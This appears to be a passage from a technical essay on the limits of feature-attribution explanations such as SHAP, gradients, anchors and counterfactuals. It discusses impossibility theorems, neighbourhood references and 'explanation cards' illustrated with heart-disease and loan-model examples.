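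Two other kinds of explanation, anchors and counterfactuals, are informative when they fix the model's class with certainty throughout a region. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above €40,000 and no previous default", together with the share of matching inputs that get the same class as x. If the share is 100%, the anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because every matching input has the same class. At 99% it is uninformative, since any finite sample might fall among the exceptions. Likewise, a counterfactual explanation is informative if it is guaranteed to be the closest input with a different class, because every closer input must then have the same class as x. Practical search algorithms do not provide this guarantee, so the counterfactuals they find fix the class of only a single point.

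A counterfactual of this second kind is the result of one more query. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of them is uninformative, as is any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations. The theorems show that finitely many facts about a function reveal nothing about its other outputs unless something limits how complicated the function can be. This also applies to a list of the model's outputs at a thousand other inputs, so the theorems are not evidence that SHAP is worse than direct queries.

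### Do gradients work for small enough changes?

Bilodeau and colleagues seem to contradict the result on gradients by claiming that gradients succeed if the neighbourhood is small enough. More exactly, for each ε there is supposed to be a distance δ at which the gradient separates functions that change by at most δε/2 from those that change by more than δε.

In their proof, δ depends on how quickly f approaches its tangent, so a different f may need a different δ. No single δ works for all differentiable functions. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the zero function and f(t) = 20t² both have a gradient of zero at t = 0. The zero function stays constant, but f changes by 0.002 within the neighbourhood, which is twice the threshold of 0.001. For any other δ, a sufficiently curved parabola also exceeds the threshold.

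The claim becomes correct if the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. Any δ up to ε/(2β) then works for every function in the class, and the user can classify f by checking whether its slope is steeper than 0.75ε. The same kind of limit makes gradients informative in the framework of Günther and colleagues, so the two theories agree once "small enough" has a fixed meaning.

A limit on the slope alone is enough for direct queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues assume it when they calculate how many queries a user needs. It is not enough for gradients or SHAP. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP because it holds even for piecewise linear functions with limited slope.

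All of this concerns worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. They trained ten on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They then checked whether the attributions showed which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To get the correct answers, they queried each network at 20 values of the feature, within 10% of its range on either side.

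SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that fits a linear model to points sampled with Gaussian noise around x sometimes did much better on the tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on images. The tabular results suggest that some trained models are smooth enough for local slopes to be useful, but a user cannot tell in advance which models these are.

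### Neighbourhood references

For a fixed x, Neighbourhood SHAP is ordinary SHAP with a different reference distribution, at least when the distance covers all features. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to it if the neighbourhood distribution gives some weight to values of the feature outside the interval the user is asking about. A Gaussian kernel of any width does this if the data extend beyond the interval.

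The amount of weight outside the interval the user asks about still matters in practice. In the earlier example with standard normal data and x = 0, a kernel with σ = 0.5 left almost no weight more than 1 away from x, so behaviour beyond that distance could barely affect the score of any model with outputs between 0 and 1. But if the user asks only about changes of up to 0.1, 76% of the neighbourhood weight lies outside the interval, and behaviour there can affect the score much more. The kernel has to be narrow compared with the changes that the user has in mind.

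The theorem does not apply to a kernel that drops to zero at the edge of the interval, because the model's behavior outside the interval cannot affect the score. The user still cannot tell from the score which way the output moves, since f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both score zero at x = 0, as they do with a Gaussian kernel. Limiting how fast the slope can change, which made gradients informative, would not help here because both functions have constant slopes.

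The problem also arises with asymmetric neighbourhoods and non-zero scores. Suppose x = 0, f(0) = 0, and the neighbours are spread evenly from −1 to 1. One model has a slope of 1 below zero and 5 above it, so it rises everywhere. Another has a slope of −5 below zero and −1 above it, so it falls everywhere. Both average 1 over the neighbourhood and therefore score −1. Whenever there are neighbours on both sides of x, the two slopes can be chosen to give either a rising or a falling model any score. No test based on the score alone can therefore guarantee better than random guessing about whether the model rises or falls. This argument follows from the definition of the score and is not a published theorem.

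With a bounded kernel and the same comparison group for every coalition, a non-zero score for feature j means that changing j must alter the output somewhere within the neighbourhood. Otherwise every difference in the calculation would be zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the difference might come from far away. With either kernel, a score of zero does not establish whether changing j affects the output, because positive and negative differences can cancel.

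The argument about deep trees also applies to Neighbourhood SHAP, though this too is inferred from the published proof, which covers only ordinary marginal SHAP. Neighbourhood scores depend on outputs for inputs that share a value with x and on one average, now taken over the neighbourhood. We can again put tiny boxes around the sampled inputs and use another box, this time inside the neighbourhood, to restore that average. This works whether the kernel is Gaussian or bounded, so neighbourhood scores are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

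Software computes a score by querying f at a finite number of inputs. A deep enough tree can match f's outputs at all of them and still return anything at the inputs in a new sample. Using inputs closer to x changes what the score measures, but it doesn't limit how complicated the model can be.

### Reporting a region with the scores

The explanation itself can provide the missing limit on how fast the gradient changes. Günther and colleagues consider an explanation that gives the gradient at x, a radius r, and a guarantee that within r of x the gradient changes by at most a stated amount per unit of distance. This explanation is informative even for the class of functions whose slopes are limited but can change abruptly, where the gradient alone is not informative.

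Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, do the same for Shapley values. The provider reports the scores at x, a region U around x, and a tolerance εⱼ for each feature. Feature j's score is guaranteed to stay within εⱼ of its value at x throughout U. Since the scores sum to f minus a fixed average, the output cannot change by more than the sum of the tolerances.

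Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tolerances sum to 0.15. Everyone in U must then score between 0.55 and 0.85, so if the bank approves scores above 0.5, it approves everyone in U. Formally, the explanation is informative for all trees and all continuous functions on this scale if U has positive probability and the tolerances sum to less than f(x) or less than 1 − f(x).

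The proof of this theorem uses only the limits that the individual scores place on the output, and the provider could state those limits directly. Limits stated directly might also be tighter, because two scores can move in opposite directions while f stays the same.

The theorem does not hold for Neighbourhood SHAP, because its baseline changes with x. When a feature is spread evenly, a linear model's neighbourhood scores are zero away from the edges of the data, so they stay stable even as the output steadily rises. A provider who wants both a local comparison and this guarantee should use one reference group for the whole region.

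### When the scores describe an additive model

Stable scores limit the output but do not show what each feature does. For that, Günther and colleagues ask whether a feature's score depends mainly on that feature's own value. They measure how much feature j's score varies among inputs in U with the same value of j, and average this variance over U. If the average is at most ε for every one of the d features, there is an additive model g with

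average of (f − g)² over U ≤ d²ε

In g, the curve for feature j gives the average score of j among inputs in U with each value of j. The gap between f and g is then a sum of d terms, one per feature, each with a mean square of at most ε. Squaring this sum gives d² products, each with an average of at most ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The additive model's typical error is at most d√ε, which is 0.1 for ten features whose scores each vary by about 0.01. An error of this size is small enough to be reassuring for outputs that range over several units, but not for probabilities near a decision threshold.

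The condition can fail even where f is perfectly additive. To the right of its jump, the jump function is 2x₂², which doesn't depend on x₁ at all. Yet feature 1's ordinary Shapley value there is 0.75(1 + x₂²):

| x₂ | Score of feature 1, whole population as reference | Score of feature 1, reference from the right of the jump only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0 |

The population scores vary with x₂ because they include comparisons with inputs across the jump, where the two features interact. A strong argument for local references is that drawing them from the region removes that interaction, so the scores describe the region correctly.

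### A card for a heart-disease prediction

An explanation card presents the scores along with the region and a plain statement of what the user may conclude. Günther and colleagues built one for a doctor who uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has an age score of −0.22, while a 53-year-old's score is about zero. The doctor might infer that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older, but this could be wrong because the scores of his other features might also change with age.

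To make the card, they find the 50 patients nearest to the one in question and use the box that contains them as the region. For each feature, the card plots these patients' scores against the feature's values, with a smooth curve through them and two dotted lines that form an envelope. To get the envelope for age, they vary each neighbour's age within the region, record how the model's output changes, and shift the resulting curve to pass through that neighbour's score. The dotted lines show the highest and lowest values of these curves at each age.

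A narrow envelope means that the plotted scores roughly match the effect of changing age for all 50 patients. A wide one means that the doctor should not read the plot that way. The researchers found both cases with the same model of 100 boosted trees. For one patient, the age scores of similar patients rose with age, but the patient's own predicted risk fell when only age increased. The envelope was wide, as it should have been. Because a good card for one patient is little guide to the next, each prediction needs its own card.

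The envelope covers the 50 patients used to draw it, but another patient in the same box could fall outside it. The box can also be large. In the full example card, it includes men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, and few doctors would consider all of these patients similar.

The envelope can also be wide where the model is simple. For the jump function, changing x₁ has no effect to the right of the jump. But each neighbour's curve lies flat at that neighbour's population score, so with x₂ between −2 and 2 the envelope runs from 0.75 to 3.75. If the references came from the region instead, the envelope would shrink to a single line at zero.

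Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misreadings in practice. One of their cards, for a rejected loan applicant, advises raising savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It states that the advice holds for any higher amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. They could state exactly where the advice holds because the model was a single decision tree and they read the limits off its splits. With a true black box, a provider can only test points inside a region, and would need a known limit on how fast f changes to rule out exceptions between those points.
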